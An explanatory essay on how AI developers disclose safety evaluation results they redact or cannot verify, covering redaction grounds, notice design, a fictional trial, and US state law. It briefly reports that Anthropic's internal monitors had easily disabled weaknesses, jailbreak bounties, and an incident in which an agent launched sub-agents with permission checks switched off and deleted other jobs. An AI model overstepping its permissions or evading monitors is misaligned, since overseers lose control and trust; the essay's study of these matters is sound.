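# How AI developers should disclose safety evaluation results they cannot report or verify in full

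## What safety evaluation reports contain and why parts are missing

A safety evaluation tests or studies whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or whether the safeguards around it work. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), run these evaluations before they release a model and publish many of the results. The published accounts are seldom complete. Some of the evidence would help a person build a weapon, some belongs to another firm, some comes from tests that nobody outside the company can repeat, and some is missing because the tests were never run. How to disclose results in these circumstances is a new question in AI, but medical journals, auditors and financial regulators have dealt with versions of it for decades.

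Developers publish safety evaluation results mainly in two kinds of document. A system card (some companies call it a model card or model report) accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from weapons-related biology to how the model behaves under pressure to lie. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. In a risk report, which appears on its own schedule, a developer argues how much risk its models pose as a whole, taking its safeguards into account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, was the first under version 3 of the company's safety policy, and Anthropic expects to issue one every three to six months. It includes models that only the company's own staff use. Anthropic writes system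 cards for releases, so a model that stays in-house may never get one. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the August risk report covered such a model, apparently more powerful than the best one on sale.

Safety tests vary widely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts biological evaluations by method and by subject. The simplest method is a set of questions with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra correctly answered 55.78% of 322 questions about virology experiments, while an expert at roughly the 80th percentile gets 31%. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate what they got. An uplift trial is an experiment on people. In one that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those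 with only the internet averaged 25%, and those working with Claude Opus 4, its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. The ratio was 2.53, below the 2.8 threshold Anthropic had set for stronger protections. Developers also test the safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method of getting past its filters that works on a whole range of forbidden questions.

Companies use these results to decide which safeguards their own models need. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards for models that reach levels of danger called High and Critical. When OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it encrypted copies of the model and put staff on call to halt suspicious work before anyone outside the company could use it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records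 that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

Safety evaluation reports have several kinds of readers outside the companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies and said such an assessment could be useful to regulators, investors, campaigners, and firms that build products on someone else's model and may inherit its liabilities. The same groups have reason to read the test results those policies depend on. Researchers at MCNAIR published a review of the chemical and biological findings for Mythos 5.1. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to ask which models, dates and types of evaluation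 its review of 141,006 test runs covered.

A fact is material if knowing it could change a reader's conclusion about the risk. The wording of a single test question probably isn't material, but Astra's refusals on one of OpenAI's biology tests are. The test has sixty multiple-choice questions and an expert mark of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. A card that gave only the lower score would leave a reader thinking that the model fell short of the experts.

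### Four situations that look alike

When a reader cannot find a result or cannot rely on it, the developer may be withholding it, may have published a figure that outsiders cannot check, may have run the test without learning anything definite, or may never have run the test. Each case calls for a different statement, because the cases differ in who lacks information and what information they lack.

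Developers often withhold information through redaction, the removal of specific content from a document before publication. Anthropic removed everything but the heading from one numbered section of its February report, citing "public safety considerations." The report also lists changes to the company's safeguards, and the third item reads only "[Redacted]." A few outsiders have seen some of the missing content. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on a version of the report with five passages that the public version lacks for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A developer that knows what it has removed can describe at least the kind of content and give the reason for removing it.

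A developer can base a safety decision on unverified results, which are published but which nobody independent of the developer has been able to check. OpenAI concluded that Astra falls short of the Critical level for biology, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, because it stayed below the threshold on four tests. Three of the four use unpublished laboratory data. One of these three tests how well a model predicts the effect of single mutations on the behaviour of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below a provisional threshold of 0.60 that OpenAI had set using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A researcher without the data can dispute the threshold but cannot rerun the test. A longer system card would help only partly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological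 tests, acknowledges that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, since the model version or the test may be private. In such cases, the developer should state which results have been checked and by whom.

Some safety tests give inconclusive results. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated (models now score too near the top for it to distinguish between them), and its targets were simulated people, so Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. Such results are still worth reporting because companies act on them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but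 it applied the safeguards for High capability anyway. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By the model's release in September, it had decided that Astra had reached that level. In such cases, it is useful for the developer to state which answers the test left open and which of them it acted on.

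Some results are missing because the developer never ran the test. The Anthropic report lists the uplift trial ratio of 2.53 under Claude Opus 4.6, but notes that the figure comes from the older Opus 4 because the company did not repeat the trial. Since Opus 4.6 is more capable, the figure may well be too low for it. Anthropic explained that it reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it is still unclear which safeguards they need. By September, its rule was that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Both rules follow the sensible principle of spending money on a test only when the result could change a decision, but they exempt nearly opposite sets of models. Readers therefore can't infer the reason from a missing result, and the developer has to state that it did not run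 the test, why not, and which older evidence it is using instead.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer never ran a test or ran it and withheld the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting evaluations, has an entry for this "file-drawer" problem, named after the drawer where scientists leave unpublished studies. Developers filling in the template would describe the legal, procedural or strategic constraints on publication and explain how they deal with the risk of selective reporting.

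### Reasons for withholding

Reports often leave out details without saying why. McCaslin and colleagues observe that model reports frequently omit basic facts about method. Haste is probably part of the explanation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers sometimes do their pre-release testing under severe time pressure. When developers withhold details deliberately, they generally do so for one or more of seven reasons.

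The best-known reason for leaving parts out is the information hazard, a true piece of information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Examples from McCaslin and colleagues include detailed instructions for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon and little-known facts about particular pathogens. They also give a sample test question on modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and about 600 words of laboratory steps blacked out, but a reader can still see what kind of task it is and how hard it is. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) similarly divides the results of biological tests into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay private.

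Developers withhold some details of their defences for security reasons. Anthropic cut material from its accounts of the customers who may use Claude without its biology filters and the contractors who search criminal forums for jailbreaks. Someone who knew exactly where the monitoring was weak could work around it. Protecting trade secrets is also a real reason to withhold text, though it serves the public less directly. In another risk report from 2026, Anthropic says it removed some text because publishing it would expose commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The company makes that judgement about its own secrets, so readers have more reason to want a second opinion on it than on a decision to withhold a pathogen's name.

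Developers also withhold test questions to keep them out of future training data. Text on the open web tends to end up in that data, and a model that has already seen the answers will score well even if it lacks the skill being tested. OpenAI describes a set of sixty questions, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, as uncontaminated because it is unpublished.

Contracts with third parties can prevent a developer or a tester from disclosing information. Anthropic's bounty programme requires outside testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start looking for jailbreaks. A company that uses a laboratory's unpublished data in a test may have no right to publish that data.

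Anthropic's work on nuclear weapons risks illustrates the remaining two grounds, government secrecy and privacy. Anthropic acknowledges that a private company can hardly evaluate these risks alone because the information is so sensitive, and it works with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the warhead stockpile. The agency drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that, according to Anthropic, allowed it to share the list with the company's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that detects worrying conversations. It could have tested the filter on real conversations, but users had not agreed to that use. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the company generated more than 300 artificial prompts instead, to protect privacy.

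The seven grounds for withholding information last for different lengths of time. A developer can publish its test questions once it retires the test, and most trade secrets lose their value within a few years because the field moves fast. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may never become safe to publish. The grounds also differ in whom they exclude. An outside evaluator can read a trade secret after signing an agreement, but only people with a government clearance can read classified material. Some grounds are legal requirements, and others are only company policy. An explanation for withholding information is therefore incomplete unless it states which ground applies and for how long.

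### A fictional case: Merrow Labs

Merrow Labs, a fictional developer, is about to release a model called Merrow 4. It recruits forty volunteers who have undergraduate science degrees but no experience working with viruses, and randomly splits them into two groups of twenty. Each volunteer has two days to write a plan for obtaining and growing a particular dangerous virus. Both groups may use the internet, and one may also use Merrow 4 with its safeguards switched off. Biologists then score each plan out of 100 without knowing which group it came from.

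The novices in the internet group average 25 points and those in the Merrow 4 group average 40, a ratio of 1.6 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.1. Before the trial, Merrow had decided that a ratio of 2.0 would count as serious help. The best estimate is below that threshold, but the interval includes it, so, as a precaution, Merrow releases the model with a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology.

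The developer can safely publish the number of volunteers, their backgrounds, the time allowed, both averages, the interval and the threshold it set in advance. It cannot safely publish the protocol, because the task sheet names the virus. The marking scheme is more dangerous still, because it lists in order everything a workable plan must contain and the mistakes that would ruin it, which would give a reader most of a recipe. Other details are harder to classify. A table of the steps at which Merrow 4 helped most would help researchers design safeguards, but it would also help an attacker decide what to ask.

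Without the marking scheme, readers don't know what earns a point, so they cannot tell whether the volunteers in the second group, who averaged 40 points, came close to a working plan or failed at the first step. The result therefore remains unverified even though the score is public. Publishing the scheme would settle the question, but Merrow has more reason to withhold it than any other document.

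## What a notice of withheld results should say

Merrow can keep its marking scheme private and still use its withholding notice to tell readers what the scheme is for, how long it is and who outside the company has read it. California law requires developers to describe the character and justification of a redaction but leaves the wording to them, and Anthropic usually includes a short paragraph near the front of the document. Readers need more than that to weigh the published conclusion. The notice should say what kind of content is missing, where it came from, why it was withheld, whether it is material, whether it supports or weakens that conclusion, who has seen it in full, and when the developer will reconsider withholding it.

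### The parts of a notice

A developer should describe what it has withheld as specifically as the hazard allows, since "some details" could mean a pathogen's name or a failed test. Above all, it should make clear whether it has left out a result or a method. Readers need the result to know what happened and the method to judge how much it means. Many facts about a test are safe to publish even when the questions are not, and STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, asks for many of them: how many questions there were and in what format, how the developer drew up the grading criteria, how closely human graders agreed, which version of the model took the test, and which safeguards were on. If the developer publishes all this, the notice has little left to cover except the questions and answers.

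The notice should also say where results were withheld and how much was left out. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, an agency that blacks out part of a document must normally show how much it removed and which legal exemption it relied on, at the spot of the deletion if that is technically feasible. Anthropic (2025) came close to this in a pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord. One of the report's main claims was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks. Anthropic noted there that it had given METR extra documentation of how it had ruled out a higher capability threshold, along with an internal team's report on that evidence, but was publishing neither. Readers could therefore tell which claim rested partly on documents they would not see.

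The company was vaguer elsewhere in the same document. It acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, and might have made that reasoning less faithful in other ways. It said only that it had shared "some further details" with METR, so readers know what the details were about but not how extensive they were.

A notice should give the reason for each omission. Anthropic's general notice in the pilot attributed redactions to the risk of misuse or commercial sensitivity, so a reader who has only that sentence cannot tell which reason applies to a given redaction. Anthropic was more specific about one set of omissions in August 2026. It runs automated monitors over its own staff's use of its models, and it admitted that there were simple ways to disable them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),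 a post on the security blog rud.is, the company described those weaknesses only in the unredacted version to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might pick them up. The post calls this reasonable but still a gap in transparency.

Someone can test a reason that specific by checking whether the secret is still a secret. Anthropic did this by asking Mythos 5, earlier models and Model 2, which it has kept in-house, to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring. According to the passage quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), none of them mentioned the weaknesses Anthropic had withheld. This is decent evidence that publishing those weaknesses would have told the models something new.

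A developer can make two checks to decide whether an omission is material. It can remove the withheld passage from its own argument and see whether the conclusion still follows, and it can ask what a sceptical reader would conclude after reading the passage. Both checks are necessary. The first will show whether the conclusion depends on a favourable test result that has been withheld. But removing an embarrassing incident makes the argument look stronger, so only the second check will reveal that the omission is material.

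The developer should then state whether the missing content would make the model look more or less dangerous. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Anthropic reported that none was as severe as those it already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news and then, rightly, changed his mind. The known vulnerabilities presumably include those that Anthropic will not describe, and by Anthropic's account the worst of them are more severe than anything a specialist found in three weeks. Anthropic thus gave readers a rough idea of how bad the vulnerabilities are without revealing how any of them works.

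Even saying whether a withheld result points towards higher or lower risk can be hazardous. If a developer tests a particular attack on its filters and says that the withheld result points towards higher risk, it suggests to attackers that the attack works. The developer can leave out the direction, but it has to do so for good results as well as bad ones. Otherwise readers will soon work out that a missing direction means a bad result.

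Readers also need to know which organisations have seen the full text, so they can send them questions and look up what they wrote. They also need to know which drafts those organisations received. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could compare them line by line. A reviewer who receives only a fuller draft can comment on the evidence but cannot tell what the public is missing.

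Finally, the notice should give a date or event that will prompt the developer to review its decision to withhold the result. For example, Anthropic could describe a monitoring weakness once it has fixed it, and could review old redactions whenever it publishes a new risk report. Without one, nobody has to review the decision, and a redaction that made sense for six months may stay in place for ten years.

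### From a summary to silence

Developers can withhold details of a result in several ways, some of which tell readers much more than others. The most informative is to replace the detail with a range or a summary. For example, "between 40% and 50%, against a threshold of 60%" tells readers nearly everything the exact score would. The range must not straddle the threshold, though, because "between 40% and 70%" would hide whether the score reached 60%, which is what readers most want to know.

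A developer chooses the wording of its own summaries, so it can make an alarming passage sound bland. Such a summary does more harm than a gap, because it gives readers no reason to worry. A summary should therefore come first only if someone independent has compared it with the original.

A marked gap in the text lets the reader see what surrounds it and often roughly how large it is. In its August report, Anthropic listed ten security controls that protect its model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They include limits on how fast data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access. According to rud.is, the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The count is useful, but also a little alarming. A reader's confidence might depend on two particular controls working as described. If every set of six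 controls is equally likely to be the one with hidden caveats, the chance that neither of those two has one is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13%.

Anthropic had an obvious reason not to mark where it withheld the six caveats, since the marks could show attackers where to look for weaknesses. Two parts of a good notice conflict here, because the more exactly a developer says where it withheld something, the more it reveals. A statement of materiality could partly make up for a less exact location. Anthropic could say, for example, whether any single caveat would allow an outsider to defeat the control.

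A heading whose content the developer has removed ranks below the marked gap. How much a reader can learn from it depends on its wording. "Results of the second uplift trial" at least shows that a second trial took place. Anthropic replaced even the title of Appendix 7.7 in the contents list of its February 2026 report. The entry reads "[Appendix redacted]" and sits between an appendix on the company's protection levels and one on the security of model weights, so a reader can only guess at the subject from the neighbouring titles.

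A general statement that the developer has removed "some text" is weaker still if it stands alone, because readers can't tell which pages are complete. Anthropic also marks the gaps, which largely solves the problem for redactions but does less for material that was never in the draft. The August report describes a series of failures in the company's own safety processes, and thezvi noticed that Anthropic calls them a "representative sample". A reader would want to know how many failures the sample came from and who chose it. Anthropic could answer the first question by giving the number of failures on record and the number described.

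The worst option is not to mention withheld results at all, because readers can't ask sensible questions about results they don't know exist. thezvi praised the August report for volunteering embarrassing material, but made the praise conditional on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it", which even a sympathetic reader has to take on trust.

### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

McCaslin and colleagues drew up the STREAM standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. When details are too hazardous to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer omit them from the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that third party in the report. The standard flags the items most likely to involve such details, but a developer may do the same with anything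 else it reasonably believes the public should not see.

The rule is a good one because a developer that withholds a passage must find someone outside the company to read it and put their name to a statement. This can be difficult, since outside readers are few and launch schedules are tight. STREAM is less helpful with the wording of the notice, as its summary checklist has no separate item for omissions. Developers following STREAM should, however, connect their overall conclusions to the evidence and state what findings would prove those conclusions wrong. This makes it much easier to judge whether an omission is material.

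*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, starts with a list of everything a reader might want to know about an evaluation. It draws 730 separate recommendations from 52 papers, selected from 748, and sorts them by stage, from the design of a test to its publication. The items most relevant to withholding are in the last two stages and cover who can get access to the data, how others may use the test later, how open the developer is about its process, and whether anyone could replicate the result. A developer could explain its reasons for withholding results in the template's entry on constraints.

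The team also checked how much of this information was already public, across 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results, most of them from ordinary tests of ability. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same thing, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of those fields and developers 0.0%. For the typical benchmark, public documentation covered 10.7% of the template.

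Hardly any of these settings can be a matter of public safety. They include the sampling temperature (how much randomness the model uses when it chooses words) and the maximum length of an answer, and neither would help anyone build a weapon. Most gaps in evaluation reports are probably oversights, or exist because nobody asked for the information. This makes deliberate withholding hard to spot, because one more blank in a mostly blank form attracts no attention. The template doesn't require evaluators to fill in every field, which keeps it practical but leaves the reason for a blank unclear. An entry reading "withheld", with a reason and a review date, would distinguish deliberate gaps from oversights and would take almost no effort.

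### An itemised list, or a refusal to confirm

American courts faced a similar problem with government records in the 1970s, and two of the practices that resulted are useful here.

Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the US Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused and submitted an affidavit stating in general terms that the documents were exempt from disclosure. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington found this inadequate. Vaughn could not argue about documents he had never seen, and a judge could not reasonably be expected to search them all for arguments on his behalf. The court told the government to list what it was withholding and give a specific justification for each item. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. A typical entry gives a document's date, author, type and length, the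 exemption the agency relies on, and the harm it expects from release. Courts allow agencies to group similar documents.

The other device is the Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that the requested records exist. It is named after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA gave this answer when Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, requested records of its efforts to persuade news organisations not to report the operation. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976) the same court accepted that such an answer could be legitimate, but it required the agency to explain its position publicly in as much detail as possible, and allowed the judge to examine secret evidence in private. In 2013 the appeals court rejected a Glomar response about drone strikes because the president and other senior officials had already discussed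 the strikes in public.

An index is the right model for nearly everything that AI developers withhold. It is well known that Anthropic has monitors and that OpenAI tests for biological risk, so admitting that a document on either subject exists does no harm. A table at the back of a risk report could list each redaction's number, location, approximate length, type and grounds, along with the name of an outside reader. The table would add perhaps two pages to a report as long as Anthropic's August report, which has 186. It would also make drafters more careful, since somebody at the company would have to write down a reason for each cut.

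The Glomar response suits the rare case in which revealing that a result exists would itself be dangerous. Suppose that a model has found an unpatched flaw in widely used software. If the developer confirms that it has results on that program, attackers know where to look. Or a government may have asked for a test against a classified threat, and confirming the request would reveal what the government is worried about. A developer in this position should give the same answer whether or not the result exists, and should explain publicly why it cannot say. In the CIA's case, a judge could examine the secret evidence and overrule the agency. A developer has no such judge, so it would have to provide an outside reader instead.

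The Glomar response is unsuitable for embarrassing incidents and for ordinary questions, such as whether the developer repeated an uplift trial on its latest model. Saying yes or no may be awkward for the developer, but neither answer would help a terrorist.

### Anthropic's notices, 2025 to 2026

The notice in the pilot report, which Anthropic finalised in October 2025, was a good start. Besides giving the two reasons, it named the readers: the company's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly, and METR. It also said that Anthropic had asked the internal team and METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, so both were free to object.

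Anthropic reused the text almost word for word in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and again in April for Mythos Preview, but the April version does not name a reviewer. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic had already shown the full text to METR, and readers could look up METR's review. In April, Anthropic wrote that the full text "will be made available to some external reviewers", who would be asked for their comments, so readers had to wait without knowing who the reviewers would be.

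The promise to let technical employees read the unredacted text survived. This is a useful safeguard because those employees know the systems and would recognise a convenient omission. A manager who cited public safety to hide a bad result would have to do so in front of the engineers who produced it. But outsiders still cannot check the redactions, and an engineer who disagrees with one works for the company and has no obvious way to tell the public.

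By August, redaction had become part of Anthropic's formal policy. The introduction to its report that month lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, along with changes to how the company governs and reviews the reports.

### The incident that Anthropic redacted in full

Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5 to review the draft of the report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and that the company asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes. Anthropic published the review, which begins with a disclosure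 that a Claude model has a conflict of interest when reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

The review was mostly favourable. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), the review found no statement that seemed knowingly false. One of its three criticisms was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which the review judged to be among the most informative about model alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

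The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the three criticisms fair and said it would have been worthwhile, with more time, to address the first two in more detail. The Next Web lists the redaction third. If the review uses the same order, Anthropic accepted the criticism about the redacted incident without saying why it could not publish a shorter version or whether it will.

The same report contains decent evidence for the review's position in Anthropic's abstracted accounts of several other failures. In one, an employee whose AI use was not being monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent launched further agents with their permission checks switched off. The company found out when one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own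 jobs, but admits that it cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists. The account leaves out who the employee was, which cluster it was and the nature of the task, but readers hardly need these details to understand what happened, how the company found out, what remains uncertain and what the company changed afterwards.

Anthropic may still have had a sound reason to treat the missing incident differently. thezvi connects it with a subsection on how well the automated monitors perform. If that is right, explaining how the monitors caught or missed the incident might expose an unfixed weakness. The incident may also involve another company, or be so distinctive that any summary would identify the method. These are stronger reasons to withhold how the incident happened than to withhold what sort of behaviour the model showed and whether it did any damage. None of them would prevent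 Anthropic from stating its reason for withholding the details.

Anthropic can no longer cite secrecy about the incident's existence as a reason, because it published the review that mentions the incident. In Glomar terms, the company has officially acknowledged the record, so the record now needs an index entry.

Anthropic did not say whether it took the withheld incident into account when it rated the risk from misalignment as low, and this affected how at least one careful reader took the whole report. thezvi found the published failures modestly reassuring, because he had expected some at least as bad, but only if the redacted material would not change the picture much. He worried that the missing incident might be worse. By the review's description, the incident is very likely material, so it would be useful for Anthropic to say whether the rating accounts for it, which it could do without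 describing what the model did.

The review did fill a different kind of gap by disclosing that senior people at Anthropic had argued on both sides over whether to raise that rating from very low. STREAM recommends that developers report notable disagreements about what their results mean, which they seldom have much reason to volunteer. A company's own model is a doubtful judge of the company's redactions, given the conflict of interest and the 24 minutes. But the model had read the incident, as almost none of the report's readers have, and Anthropic published the model's criticism when it could have cut that too.

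### Merrow's notice, twice

Merrow's first draft of a notice for its virus trial runs to two sentences:

> We have omitted some details of our biology evaluations for safety and other reasons. Outside experts have reviewed our approach.

Both sentences are true, and a reader can do nothing with either. The company's second draft is longer:

> In section 4 we report a trial in which 40 novices planned how to obtain and grow a dangerous virus. We have removed three items from that section: the task sheet (2 pages), which names the virus; the marking scheme (11 pages), which sets out the steps of a workable plan; and a table (half a page) of the steps at which Merrow 4 helped most. We removed all three because they could help someone cause harm, and we removed nothing from the section for commercial reasons. The marking scheme is material because without it you cannot judge for yourself how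 close a plan came to working. Our markers think a workable plan would need at least 80 points out of 100, and the best plan in either group scored 58. The table points towards higher risk than the averages do, because Merrow 4 helped far more with some steps than with others. We do not think the task sheet would change a reader's conclusion. The Tarn Institute, which is independent of Merrow, read all three items in full in May, and its statement follows this notice. We will reconsider withholding the table in our next risk report, due within six months. We do not expect to publish the task sheet or the marking scheme.

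The new notice replaces "some details" with three items, and gives lengths and a location. A reader of the first draft might have wondered whether Merrow had left out a second trial with worse results. The new wording doesn't prove that it hadn't, but it commits Merrow to a complete list for the section. If a fourth item came to light, the notice would be false.

In the revised notice, Merrow gives one reason instead of "safety and other reasons" and denies withholding anything for the reason readers are most likely to suspect. If Merrow had also cut a paragraph to protect a trade secret, it would have had to list that paragraph separately.

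The two scores are the most useful details because they let readers interpret an average of 40 points. Merrow still can't print the scheme, but it can print the mark at which a plan becomes workable and the best mark anyone achieved, since neither figure contains a step of the recipe. Readers have to take the 80 on trust, which is why the notice calls the scheme material even after summarising it, and why it matters that somebody at the Tarn Institute has read the original.

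The sentence about the table belongs in the notice because it makes the model look worse, though Merrow's communications staff would probably want to cut it for the same reason. The ratio of 1.6 is an average, so it understates the danger from a person who is stuck at only one step if Merrow 4 is good at that step. The sentence doesn't reveal which steps the model is good at.

"Outside experts have reviewed our approach" was the most misleading part of the first draft. Readers may assume that the experts read the marking scheme, when they may have seen only a slide describing the trial. The replacement states which institute reviewed which items, and in which month. The table and the marking scheme have different review dates because their hazards differ. Merrow may be able to publish the table once its filters handle those steps well, but the marking scheme will remain usable as instructions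 for as long as the virus exists.

After publishing the notice, Merrow should still refuse to identify the virus. If a reporter asks whether it was smallpox, the company should neither confirm nor deny it, and should give the same reply about every other virus the reporter names. If it denied the wrong guesses, the reporter could work out the right one by elimination.

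## Legal duties to disclose and legal limits on disclosure

Merrow's second notice discloses more than any current law would require. The closest legal model is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their safety tests. They may redact what they publish, but they must explain the redactions. New York has copied most of SB 53 in a law that takes effect in 2027, and the European Union has a looser, voluntary code. Older laws against misleading the public and investors also apply, and California sued OpenAI under laws of this kind in November 2026.

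### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under the official text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish two documents. The first is a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must review it every year and, if they materially change it, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The second is a transparency report, due by the time a new or substantially modified model reaches outside users. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card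 that includes this information meets the reporting requirement.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Merrow's virus trial clearly qualifies. Anthropic's inconclusive test of influence campaigns probably doesn't, so the company could have left it out of its system card without breaking this law.

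A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. These grounds do not include avoiding embarrassment or keeping test questions out of training data, although a developer could argue that an unpublished test is a trade secret. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

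The act doesn't define "character" or "justification". A developer could probably comply by naming the kind of content it removed and the reason for removing it, without saying whether that content is material or whether it is favorable or unfavorable.

The wording has a larger gap. A developer must explain its redactions when it removes information from a document, but the document need only contain summaries, and the act doesn't specify how detailed they must be. If the drafter never included the information, there is arguably no redaction to explain. Merrow would have to explain its redactions if it published a full account of its trial with eleven pages blacked out, but arguably not if it wrote a single paragraph that left out the marking scheme. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend the less detailed document.

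The act also bans developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Merrow reports that the best plan in its trial scored 58, and later finds that a marker typed 58 for 85. If Merrow had checked the marks in the usual way, the exception should protect it. If two of its biologists had already questioned the figure and nobody had checked it, Merrow's honest belief in the figure would not be enough to qualify for the exception.

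A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, even though the ban on misleading statements applies to them.

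The act requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, and giving one to an evaluator doesn't count. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The act exempts these summaries from California's public-records law, so officials may learn about the risks of a model such as Anthropic's in-house Model 2 from a document that journalists can't obtain through a public-records request.

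Under SB 53, a developer cannot use a contract or policy to stop employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reasonably believes that the company redacted a bad score on the pretext of "public safety" can therefore report it. The protection covers disclosure to officials and to certain people within the company, but not to the press.

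### New York's RAISE Act and the European code

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The revised text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the five grounds for redaction, the "character and justification" wording and the five-year retention period for unredacted information. It also has the same ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception.

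New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mostly in enforcement. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and it may consider further publication requirements that would help transparency. That power could matter a good deal for redactions, because the office could try to specify what a justification must contain without waiting for the legislature. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

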